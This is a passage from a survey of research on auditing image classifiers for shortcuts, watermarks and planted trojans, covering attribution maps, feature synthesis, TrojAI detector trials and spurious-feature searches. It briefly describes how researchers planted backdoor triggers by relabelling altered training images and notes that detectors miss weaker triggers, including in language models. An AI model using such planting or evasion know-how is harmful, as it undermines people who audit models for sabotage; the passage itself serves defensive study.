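*Detection* means finding out that a network is unusual, and *localisation*, as Denain and Steinhardt use the word, means finding the images on which it behaves unusually. For the class-number networks, they calculated an anomaly score for each of 40 ordinary pictures and 40 pictures with a number. An AUROC above 50% means the numbered pictures tend to have higher scores, and Denain and Steinhardt treat values between 40% and 60% as no better than guessing.

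| Training images with the number | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 53% | 51% |
| 30% | 77% | 77% | 55% | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 80% | 53% | 64% |
| 100% | 42% | 69% | 53% | 57% |

Integrated Gradients did worst when every training image carried the number, a result that Denain and Steinhardt call surprising and don't explain. The most likely reason is that ordinary pictures are unusual for this network, which was trained only on numbered ones. It often misclassifies ordinary pictures, and each map explains the class that its own network predicts. The network's maps of ordinary pictures can therefore differ from the reference maps as much as its maps of numbered pictures do.

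For example, suppose the network trained with numbers on 30% of images has an average anomaly score of 1.1 on ordinary pictures and 1.4 on numbered ones. These scores help to separate the two groups. If the network trained with numbers on every image averages about 1.6 on both, it is more obviously faulty, but its scores can't be used to tell which pictures have numbers. Results from two other versions of LPIPS support this explanation. Their AUROCs were 33% and 35%, so ordinary pictures usually had higher scores than numbered ones.

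A low localisation score can therefore mean that a network's behaviour has changed everywhere. This matches the earlier distinction between a mark that replaces the real object and one that counts only when it is present.

The attribution methods did much better with backdoors, where their AUROCs were between 94% and 100%. This may be because a trigger changes the faulty network's prediction, so its map explains a different class from the reference maps. An auditor could find the same pictures by comparing the networks' predictions alone. A printed number need not change the prediction if it matches the picture's true class, as it did in training, so the class-number networks are a better test of what maps add.

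### Trojans with recognisable triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether tools could help people name a trigger. They planted 12 *trojans* (backdoors) in one pretrained ResNet-50 by training it for two more rounds on altered ImageNet data. Each trigger was something most people would recognise.

| Type | Triggers | How the researchers planted them | Success rate |
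|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted the patch onto 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in that style and changed the label | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images, which already contained the object | 31–43% |

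The success rate is how often the trigger works on new images, similar to the spurious score. The links between triggers and classes were arbitrary. For example, a smiley made the network label any picture a "bullfrog", and a fork made it label any picture a "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one kind of picture. A green star, for instance, made the network label wallets as orangutans. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the trojans.

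The training images altered to plant a trojan have false labels, whereas a typical shortcut, such as a stamp on dog pictures, appears on correctly labeled images.

### Attribution maps and the edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patch triggers. This gave the methods an advantage, since a real auditor may not have such images. For each of 100 images, they correlated each method's map with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. They did this for the ResNet-50 and for VGG-19, another image network with the same patch trojans.

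*Occlusion*, which hides parts of the image, was the only one of the 16 methods that consistently beat a simple edge detector. Casper and colleagues add that five others, including input gradients and LIME, beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly. Clark and colleagues later found a similar problem with watermarks.

Denain and Steinhardt interpret the same result more favourably, saying that most of the attribution methods could approximately locate the trigger, although they did not beat the simple baseline. Both descriptions can be correct, because a map can point to the right place and still have a modest correlation with the mask. The patches covered about 8% of each training image. A map that highlighted a quarter of such a patch and nothing else would be very helpful to an auditor, but its correlation with the mask would be about 0.48.

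The less favourable reading still seems more relevant to auditing. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so a map that performs no better provides little evidence about what the network has learned. Casper and colleagues also don't report maps of the same images from a model without trojans, so some of the highlighting may only reflect how much the patch stands out.

### How feature synthesis works

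Feature synthesis reverses the roles in training: the weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the pixels. To synthesise an *adversarial patch*, for example, an auditor chooses a class and follows these steps:

1. Start with a patch of random pixels.
2. Paste it onto ordinary images at random positions, with small random changes.
3. Run the network and calculate how each pixel in the patch affects the score for the chosen class.
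4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat many times.

The search looks for the patch p that maximises

average of log P(chosen class | image with p) − λR(p)

where R(p) is a penalty for properties such as noisy texture and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The auditor doesn't need marked images for the search because the trained weights already contain the link between the trigger and the class. If a smiley strongly raises the score for "bullfrog", the gradients can lead the search towards a smiley even if the auditor has never seen one in the data. The auditor must choose a class for each search, so checking every ImageNet class could take 1,000 searches.

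The search can also succeed without revealing the trigger. A picture of a bullfrog raises the bullfrog score too, and so can a fine pattern that looks meaningless to people. The nine methods in this study try to avoid such results in different ways:

- *TABOR* tries to reconstruct a trigger while penalising large or intense changes.
- *Feature visualisation* generates an image that strongly activates either the output for a class or an internal unit linked to it. The researchers tried each option with two ways of representing the image, making four methods.
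- *Adversarial patches* follow the steps above.
- *RFLA-Perturb* changes the internal activations of an image generator, so that the patches look more like pictures of things.
- *RFLA-Gen* retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches.
- *SNAFUE* first synthesises patches, then searches 265,457 natural images for ones that produce similar activations in the network. It keeps the ten that best trigger the chosen class.

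Casper and colleagues developed the last two methods themselves.

### What people recognised

To judge the methods, the researchers recruited 1,000 people and split them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. It includes only the best of the four versions of feature visualisation, since the other three averaged between 12% and 24%.

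| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation (best version) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No single method helped people find more than half of the triggers on average. Showing the images from all nine methods gave the best overall result, 49%, but it was not significantly better than RFLA-Perturb. Casper and colleagues recommend building a toolbox of several methods, because it was hard to predict which would work for a given trigger. If an auditor could choose the best method for each trigger, the average would be about 72%. The lower result for all nine together suggests that poor images made the good ones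 harder to use.

Stronger triggers were not always easier to find. People rarely recognised the style triggers, even though these worked at least 82% of the time. The natural object triggers worked less than half the time, yet three methods helped people identify them in more than 70% of cases. Several methods produce a patch that fits in one part of an image, which poorly represents a style that covers the whole image. Heat maps have a similar problem with tints and blurs.

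Results were better for some individual styles. With TABOR's images, 45% of participants correctly chose jellybeans, and with RFLA-Gen's, 43% correctly chose elephant skin. These figures are well above 12.5%, but the true baseline could be higher. If a method tends to produce colourful speckles for any network, people may choose jellybeans whether or not the network has that trojan. A survey with images from a clean network would have shown how often this happens.

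The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. It did worse than people overall, so they recommend human trials for now.

### The 2024 competition

The benchmark then became a competition at a 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* described methods for finding style triggers as especially useful. Entrants had to help people recognise the 12 known triggers more than 49% of the time, or identify four secret triggers by any means. The secret triggers were all natural objects and worked on only 18% to 40% of images.

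*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the final ranking for the known triggers.

| Entry | Place | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1 | Trains an image generator to make patches and selects the best | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | 2 | Synthesises a patch, describes it in words and redraws it | 3 of 4 |
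| TextCAVs | 3 | Ranks words by how strongly they affect a class | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4 | Synthesises whole images for a class | 3 of 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. A further entrant used the existing SNAFUE method on the secret triggers and found one of the four.

TextCAVs does not need example images of every concept, as concept tests such as TCAV do. It uses a trained linear layer to convert CLIP's numerical representation of a word into a direction in the suspect network's activations, then works like TCAV. *TextCAVs* (2024) uses a language model to make the list of words, so nobody has to suspect the trigger in advance, but the list must still include a word for it.

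The method then subtracts the sensitivities measured in an ordinary ImageNet network. Suppose the sensitivity of the "cicada" score to "insect" is 0.90 in the trojaned network and 0.88 in the ordinary one, while its sensitivity to "fork" is 0.30 and 0.02. The difference is 0.02 for "insect" and 0.28 for "fork", so the method points to "fork" as the sign of the trojan, even though the trojaned network's score is more sensitive to "insect".

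RFLA-Gen2 also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one. The published descriptions of FEUD and Prototype Generation mention no such comparison. There were only four secret triggers, so this is weak evidence that the comparison explains RFLA-Gen2's better results, but it is consistent with the findings about reference models in earlier sections.

This comparison is easier for trojans than for many shortcuts. The organisers had added the trojans to a pretrained network, so a nearly identical network without them was available. If a network learned a shortcut from its original training data, there may be no version without it, and another network trained on the same data would probably have the same shortcut.

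### Realistic pictures of the wrong trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's results for each known trigger. FEUD first synthesises a rough patch, and an image-captioning step describes it. A diffusion model, which generates realistic images, then redraws the patch using that description.

FEUD worked well for the clownfish, which 92% of people recognised, and the sandwich, which 88% recognised. But only 3% recognised the apple, which FEUD described as "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". For the elephant-skin style, which 5% recognised, it described a plate of food with a banana. If the first patch is unclear, the later steps can turn it into a clear picture of something else, which could mislead an auditor more than an obviously meaningless pattern would.

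FEUD averaged about 45% over the 12 triggers, slightly below the 47% for RFLA-Perturb in the original study. On the style triggers it averaged 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find patch and natural-object triggers using several methods, but that style triggers "remain elusive".

### Planted triggers and natural weaknesses

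Casper and colleagues warn that planted trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary faults, because planting one tends to create a strong association. Denain and Steinhardt give the same warning about their own tests, in which the reference networks were unusually alike and half of the backdoors appeared in 30% to 50% of the training images. They conclude that failing such a test is strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, but that passing it proves little. Casper and colleagues are less sure that failing their benchmark means a tool has no value.

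When a method fails to detect a planted fault, that is strong evidence only about that kind of fault. Integrated Gradients missed five of the six backdoors but detected all four class-number networks, so rejecting it for missing the backdoors would have been a mistake. But if a method misses a bold patch that works 95% of the time, there is little reason to expect it to find a similar but weaker one.

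There is some evidence that feature synthesis also finds weaknesses that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 to find natural pictures that would make it confuse similar classes. Pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope, for example, could make the network classify the envelope as a carton, perhaps because cats often appear in boxes in the training data. In 963 of 5,000 searches, the best picture fooled the network at least half the time.

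When researchers used SNAFUE to look for natural pictures that would make the network mistake clothes for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 worked that often. The planted patches linked equally unrelated classes at least 92% of the time. Natural weaknesses between unrelated classes may be rare, or SNAFUE may be poor at finding them, but the planted links were much stronger than any it found in this experiment.

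Reese and colleagues compared planted and natural weaknesses more directly in their report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested trojan detectors. One of the two main approaches was *trigger inversion*, a form of feature synthesis that searches for a trigger and treats a very effective one as evidence of a trojan.

In most of the first 12 rounds of testing, which covered both images and text, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. These networks had often undergone stronger *adversarial training* (training on deliberately misleading inputs), but this pattern did not appear in every round.

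The researchers then synthesised small patches for clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. In some of the trojaned networks, a patch changed the prediction more than 80% of the time. When the original sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same misclassification as the trigger, and most of them looked similar to it. This is good evidence that feature synthesis can recover a planted trigger without any marked images. In one case, however, a patch had the same effect as a trigger made with an image filter, so a patch can reproduce a trigger's effect without showing what the trigger looks like.

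After the researchers excluded patches that had recovered a planted trigger, the clean and trojaned networks were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining patches of the same type worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". This difference makes false alarms easier to avoid when looking for sabotage, but a detector tuned to nearly perfect triggers may miss the weaker effects that matter when looking for ordinary shortcuts.

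TrojAI's tests on language models gave mixed results on how well detectors find weaker triggers. In question-answering models, the median drop in AUROC with weaker triggers was less than 0.05. In a later round with larger language models, four detectors scored perfectly on strong triggers, but their scores on weaker ones varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. That comparison included only 12 models with weak triggers.

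Li and colleagues could adjust the strength of the planted reliance in their 130 artificial vision models. When the reliance was weaker, their AI agent's descriptions predicted a model's behaviour less accurately. The correct description also predicted behaviour less accurately in these cases, so the agent's failure to find the right feature doesn't fully explain the drop.

The agent also did worse when a detector relied on an unusual association, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons on men. People and AI agents that rely on general knowledge will probably think of familiar associations first, so an arbitrary planted mark could be harder for them to find than a natural shortcut of the same strength.

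## Which audits have found watermarks that nobody planted?

ImageNet's photographs come from the web, where sellers and photo agencies often watermark their pictures. Some of these watermarks accidentally became shortcuts, as the photographer's tag on the horse pictures did. The auditors didn't know in advance which class to inspect, so they had to notice a possible shortcut first and then test whether networks used it.

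### The writing on the cartons

The best-documented case is "carton", the class for cardboard boxes. Many of its training images have Chinese characters across the centre, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) calls this a newly found shortcut, but *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) also credits *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019).

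That earlier study applied Spectral Relevance Analysis, the heat-map clustering method from the horse study, to ImageNet. It ranked the classes by how clearly their heat maps split into groups, so people knew where to start looking. A clear split doesn't always mean a watermark. For example, the class "laptop" stood out because it contained many nearly identical copies of one picture.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how this kind of clustering revealed that a pretrained VGG-16 network used the characters to predict "carton". Many carton images also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner. Networks probably didn't learn those, because developers usually crop images to the centre before training.

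Li, Evtimov and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50, and the maps highlighted the watermark's characters. The network also correctly classified only 48% of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set, none of which had the watermark, compared with 76% of images over all classes. This suggested that it relied on the watermark, but a class can have low accuracy for many reasons, so the researchers also ran an insertion test. They wrote the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in half-transparent white, across the centre of every validation image, and called the result ImageNet-W.

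The table shows the changes in percentage points for some of the networks. The three ViT models are vision transformers of increasing size.

| Network | Accuracy without the watermark | Change over all classes | Change for cartons | Change in average "carton" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
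| ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |

Text written across the pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons from 48% to 88%. This is the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because the text should have made the cartons harder to recognise.

The drop in accuracy over all classes, which averaged 10.7 points across the networks, is harder to interpret. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of the new errors probably went to other classes. Some of these errors may not come from a learned shortcut, since a watermark can disturb a network that never trained on one. The overall drop also makes the larger transformers look almost free of the shortcut, although the watermark helped them with cartons nearly as much as it helped ResNet-50.

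Adding the watermark raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 points, even though CLIP learned from captioned web images instead of ImageNet's labels. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP. A developer who switches datasets may therefore get the same shortcut.

### Choosing the right imitation

The researchers also tried other texts on ResNet-50.

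| Text on the images | Change over all classes | Change for cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

They conclude that the network responds to the presence of a watermark, not its content. This is only partly right, because the benefit for cartons varies tenfold with the text. They suggest the effect is stronger when the text looks more like the original watermarks, which have dense, complex characters.

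An auditor who tested the English word would have seen carton accuracy rise by 8 points, or four of the 50 images, and might have dropped the idea. The Japanese text reduced overall accuracy less than the English or Arabic text did, but it raised carton accuracy more. The drop in overall accuracy that a text causes is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the network links that text to the class.

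### Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes

Once auditors know about a mark, they can check every other class for it with little extra work. Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet pictures and made four marked copies of each, with seven random characters in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or seven random digits. They ran the pictures through 20 pretrained networks and calculated an AUROC for each class, which is above 0.5 if the class's score tends to be higher for marked pictures and below 0.5 if lower.

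Chinese characters had much stronger effects than the other three kinds of text. They affected classes including "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". The other texts had their strongest effects on classes like "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is a reasonable clue. This comparison is a useful control because a general reaction to writing would have favoured the same classes in every script.

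In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters. That count includes classes whose scores went down, so some classes respond to the absence of a watermark. A class can also be sensitive to the mark even if adding the mark never makes the network predict that class. If the characters raise the "broom" score of every picture from about 2 to 3, the AUROC can be close to 1, but the network will still predict "dog" for a picture with a "dog" score of 15.

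*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) had already identified filters in a VGG-16 network that responded to watermarks on pictures of safes, and found that several other classes used the same filters. The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another and found that they helped the network to recognise safes but were not essential.

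### Letters on an apple

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found a different watermark without starting from a marked picture. To make a *visual counterfactual*, an image altered so that the network chooses another class, the researchers take an image x₀ and a target class k, then search for the image x that maximises

log P(k | x), with distance(x, x₀) ≤ ε

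The budget ε limits the total change. The result depends on how they measure distance:

distance = ( Σ |x_i − x₀,i|^p )^(1/p)

Suppose one change alters a single pixel value by 1, and another alters 100 values by 0.1 each. With p = 2, both have a distance of 1, so the search can spread small changes over the whole background. With p = 1, the distances are 1 and 10, so the search tends to make extreme changes to a few pixels, which then look like coloured specks. Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5, which gives distances of 1 and about 2.2. The changes then stay mostly on the object without shrinking to specks.

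The method also needs an adversarially trained network. In an ordinary network, faint noise can change the prediction, so the counterfactual shows nothing a person can recognise. The robust network in this study was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 (57.5% against 76.0%), so the researchers had to check separately whether their findings applied to ordinary networks.

When the researchers asked for "granny smith", the green apple, letter-like shapes kept appearing in the images, including one that began as a picture of a bell pepper. Almost no apple pictures in the training set had text in the scene itself, so the researchers suspected watermarks and checked the class by hand. Of about 1,300 training images, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those came from the photo agency iStockphoto.

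They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. ResNet-50's precision for "granny smith", the share of images it gave that label that show the apple, fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. If the test set had 30 pictures of Granny Smiths, which fits the published percentages, the model mistook the following numbers of other pictures for Granny Smiths.

| Network | Overall accuracy, unmarked | Overall accuracy, marked | False "granny smith" labels, unmarked | False "granny smith" labels, marked |
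|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 14 | 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 3 | 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 3 | 13 |

If the test set had 30 images for each of the 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 made about 4,100 more errors with the watermark, or four per class on average. "Granny smith" gained 19 false labels, so the link seems real. But it is very weak, because 22 false labels among 30,000 images would give a spurious score below 0.001. Adebayo and colleagues would have counted this network as normal, since their threshold was 0.1. Precision dropped so much partly because there were few false labels without the watermark.

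Most of the lost accuracy came from images being misclassified into other classes. Boreiko and colleagues point out that the lines in this watermark resemble features of classes such as bows and safety pins.

The same method showed that the robust network associated white sharks with the bars of diving cages. When the starting image was a coral reef, the counterfactual for "tiger shark" contained a shark, but the one for "white shark" contained only a grid. An auditor could notice this without any pictures of white sharks.

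### Searching every class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for discoveries of this kind. Their robust ResNet-50 represents each image as 2,048 numbers near its output. To get a class score, the network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. *Neural PCA* takes these weighted numbers for all the training images of one class and finds the directions in which they vary most. For example, one direction may separate hummingbirds at a feeder from hummingbirds in a bush.

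Let ψ be an image's list of weighted numbers, ψ̄ the class average and v a direction of length 1. The direction's contribution to the class score is

α = (sum of the entries of v) × (ψ − ψ̄) · v

Suppose an image is described by only two numbers and differs from the class average by (2, 1), so its score is 3 above average. The direction (0.8, 0.6) contributes 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08, and the direction (−0.6, 0.8) contributes 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. These add up to 3, nearly all of it from the first direction.

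The search narrows down the candidates in three steps:

1. For each class, keep the 128 directions with the most variation.
2. For each direction, start from a plain grey image and synthesise a picture that makes α as large as possible.
3. Keep the ten directions whose pictures the network most confidently assigns to the class.

A person then looks at each synthetic picture, the five training images with the highest α, and Grad-CAM maps. The person marks the direction as spurious if the picture mainly shows something other than the class object, the five images consistently show that same thing, and the maps mostly highlight it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

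The examples Neuhaus and colleagues discuss are objects and scenery, such as feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas. Pasting a feeder into a photograph could look unnatural, so they searched nine million images for real pictures that contained the feature but not the class object. Four networks labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some that showed a bee, which has its own ImageNet class.

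The researchers built a test set from 100 of the features, with 75 such pictures for each feature. They kept only pictures that at least two of their four networks had misclassified, so the set can show that these mistakes happen but can't be used to measure how often a feeder causes one.

### Ranking images by their shortcuts

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also used a robust network, but examined single units instead of combinations. For each class, the researchers chose the five units that contributed most to the class score on average. People inspected the images that activated each unit most, along with heat maps and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the feature. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes.

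This took more human labour than neural PCA. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, five people voted on each pair, which would mean about 25,000 judgements. The criteria were also looser, since a feature could count even if it couldn't trigger the class on its own. The totals of 322 and 630 therefore don't measure the same thing.

Moayeri and colleagues then gave every image a *spuriosity* score. For each spurious unit of the class, they subtracted the class average from the image's activation and divided by the standard deviation, and they averaged the results across units. If a class has two spurious units and an image is two standard deviations above average on one and one above on the other, its score is 1.5. The *spurious gap* is a network's accuracy on the ten validation images of a class with the highest scores minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest.

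All 89 networks in the comparison did worse on the images with low scores. The gaps for individual classes were highly correlated between networks, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method. In some classes the gap was negative, usually because the feature was more strongly associated with another class.

The spurious gap is weaker evidence than an insertion test because the images it compares differ in more than the shortcut. For example, an otter on land may also be further away or partly hidden by grass. However, the spurious gap requires no image editing, so it can measure the effect of a feature that is hard to add convincingly, such as rippling water.

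### Automatic suspects

More recent methods use language models to suggest shortcuts, so people have fewer images to inspect. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes one called BEE. A captioning model describes the training images, a program extracts key phrases, and a language model removes those related to any of the classes. The remaining phrases, such as "firemen", are candidate shortcuts.

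To rank them, BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's representations of the images, starting each class's weights at CLIP's representation of the class name. During training, the weights for "fire truck" may drift towards "firemen". If w_k is the final weight vector of class k and m(c) represents phrase c, the score is

w_k · m(c) − (lowest value of w_j · m(c) over all classes j)

If "firemen" scores 0.30 with "fire truck" and its lowest score with any class is 0.05, subtracting the two gives 0.25. The ranking doesn't need images on which the shortcut fails, and that would have helped with the cartons. On its website, bit-ml, the team describes the output of the version published in 2026 as a shortlist of concepts to test.

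For the test, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each prompt and checked by hand that they matched it.

| Images | Correct class | Suspected wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% (fire truck) |
| Peafowl with firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0.0% (American lobster) |
| Bernese mountain dog near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

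The predicted wrong class is better evidence than the loss of accuracy, especially for the firemen. The loss alone would not be convincing, since adding people or food can make an animal smaller or less central. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the peafowl also fell from 100% to 30.1%, so the problem isn't specific to CLIP. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours of computing, and each further model then took about two minutes to analyse.

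SAIA, an AI agent that Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built, found that two widely used networks relied on undocumented background cues. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, a network for detecting objects in traffic, used crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

*SpurLens* (2025) describes an automatic search for cues that mislead multimodal language models, which accept images and text. The search can evaluate a proposed cue only if it appears often enough in the images. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes each suspected shortcut as a rule that a computer can check exactly. A rule such as "has a faint watermark" is harder to check in images because that requires a detector that already recognises the mark.

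### Marks these searches would miss

In all the successful audits, people or programs compared many images. This helps because a single tagged carton looks like an oddity rather than part of a pattern. The marks were also visible and easy to describe, so the auditors could imitate them on other pictures. The sensor pattern that Müller and colleagues planted is neither visible nor easy to describe. A person could look at five training images with that pattern and see nothing in common, and a captioning model would leave it out of its captions.

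Audits can also miss visible marks. A caption for a picture of a carton may mention the box but not the writing on it. Neural PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, so it may discard a mark that appears on only a few images, even though a few can be enough for a network to learn from.

The search that produced the 630 features missed the hummingbird feeders, the graffiti and the eucalyptus. Neuhaus and colleagues tested the robust network from that search and found that it relied on all three.

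Comparing two searches could give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts remain. Suppose one finds 300, another finds 200, and 100 appear on both lists. The second search has found a third of the first one's list, so if it also found a third of all shortcuts, there are about 600 in total, about 200 of which neither search found. This assumes the searches are independent. But both of these relied on robust networks and on people recognising what they saw, so they would tend to miss the same faint marks, and the estimate would be too low.

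## Do a model's internal representations or its training examples reveal a mark?

When a network learns to use a mark, the mark affects what the layers compute as well as what the network predicts. Some training images also contributed more than others to the link between the mark and the class. An auditor can search the layers' outputs and the training images without knowing what the mark looks like, but she still has to show that what she finds affects the predictions.

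### Directions for writing and reading a concept

A convolutional layer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network records a concept such as "sky" or "fur" by shifting the embedding in a particular direction. Concept activation vectors rely on the same idea, but the auditor has to choose the concept and supply examples. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) describes a way to find these directions without naming any concepts first.

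Their method learns two directions for each concept. The *encoding direction* s is the direction in which the concept shifts the embedding. The *decoding direction* w is the one to measure along to find out how much of the concept is present. The two can differ because embeddings also contain unrelated variation. In the simplest case,

x = αs + βd

where α is the amount of the concept, and β is the amount of unrelated variation along a direction d. To recover α, w must ignore d (w · d = 0) and respond to s by exactly one unit (w · s = 1).

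Suppose s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), so w = (1, −1). If α = 3 and β = 2, the embedding is x = 3s + 2d = (5, 2), and w · x = 5 − 2 = 3, which equals α. Subtracting 3s removes the concept and leaves the unrelated part, 2d = (2, 2). Subtracting 3w would give (2, 5), which still mixes s and d. An auditor therefore needs w to detect a mark and s to remove it.

The method learns all the pairs together by balancing several goals:

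- Each w, with a threshold b, acts as a detector whose output σ(w · x − b) lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1 and makes only a few detectors respond to each patch. It also penalises detectors that respond to almost everything or almost nothing.
- The estimate of s for each detector comes from the patches to which that detector responds. It is cov(x, w · x) ÷ var(w · x), or how the embedding changes as the reading increases.
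- Each w should be at right angles to the encoding directions of all the other concepts, so that they don't distort its reading.
- If the embeddings move to a point where every detector is undecided, the network's own prediction should be as uncertain as possible.

The last goal connects the directions to what the network uses. If the detectors had missed an important feature, the network could still make a confident prediction at that point.

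### The watermarked rook

To test this on a known shortcut, Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks in pictures of chess pieces. They watermarked half the rook pictures with the word "rook" in the top left corner. The network scored 93% on unmarked test pictures, but it labelled every watermarked picture as a rook.

They then learned six pairs of directions from the training pictures. One detector matched the watermark with an *intersection over union* (IoU) of 0.85. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so two regions of equal size must share about 92% of their area to reach 0.85. But the layer divided each picture into a two-by-two grid, so the detector could locate the watermark only to the nearest quarter of the picture.

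The researchers also calculated an encoding direction using their knowledge of which pictures had the watermark. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.99, where 1 means two directions are identical.

To test influence, they moved the embeddings along the encoding direction and recorded whether the probability of each class rose or fell. The resulting score runs from −1 (a consistent fall) to 1 (a consistent rise), and a comparison with random directions shows whether it is statistically significant. The watermark direction scored 1 for "rook" and −1 for the other two classes. The score doesn't measure the size of the change, so it can't distinguish a weak influence from a strong one.

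Finally, they corrected the network without retraining it:

x′ = ReLU(x − mks)

Here m is the detector's output, so the correction applies mainly where the detector finds a watermark. The amount k brings the reading down to the average for patches without one.

| Test pictures | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces, unmarked | 93% | 92% |
| All pieces, marked | 34% | 65% |
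| Marked bishops | 0% | 50% |
| Marked knights | 0% | 72% |
| Marked rooks | 100% | 73% |

When the researchers replaced s with a random direction, accuracy on marked pictures stayed the same in nine of ten trials and rose by 15 points in the other. Using the decoding direction didn't help, which fits the worked example. The improvement from s therefore probably didn't come from disturbing the network arbitrarily. After the repair, the network still labeled 30% of marked bishops as rooks, and its accuracy on unmarked rooks fell from 92% to 82%.

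This search was easy because the watermark was bold and common, the researchers knew it was there, and they had only six detectors to inspect. They learned up to 512 pairs for a ResNet-18 and up to 2,048 for a ResNet-50. To name those detectors, they compared them with images annotated with about 1,200 concepts and counted a detector as interpretable if its IoU exceeded 0.04. If a mark isn't among the annotated concepts, its detector will get the wrong name or none, and a person will have to recognise the mark from examples.

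### Finding a feature that the network doesn't use

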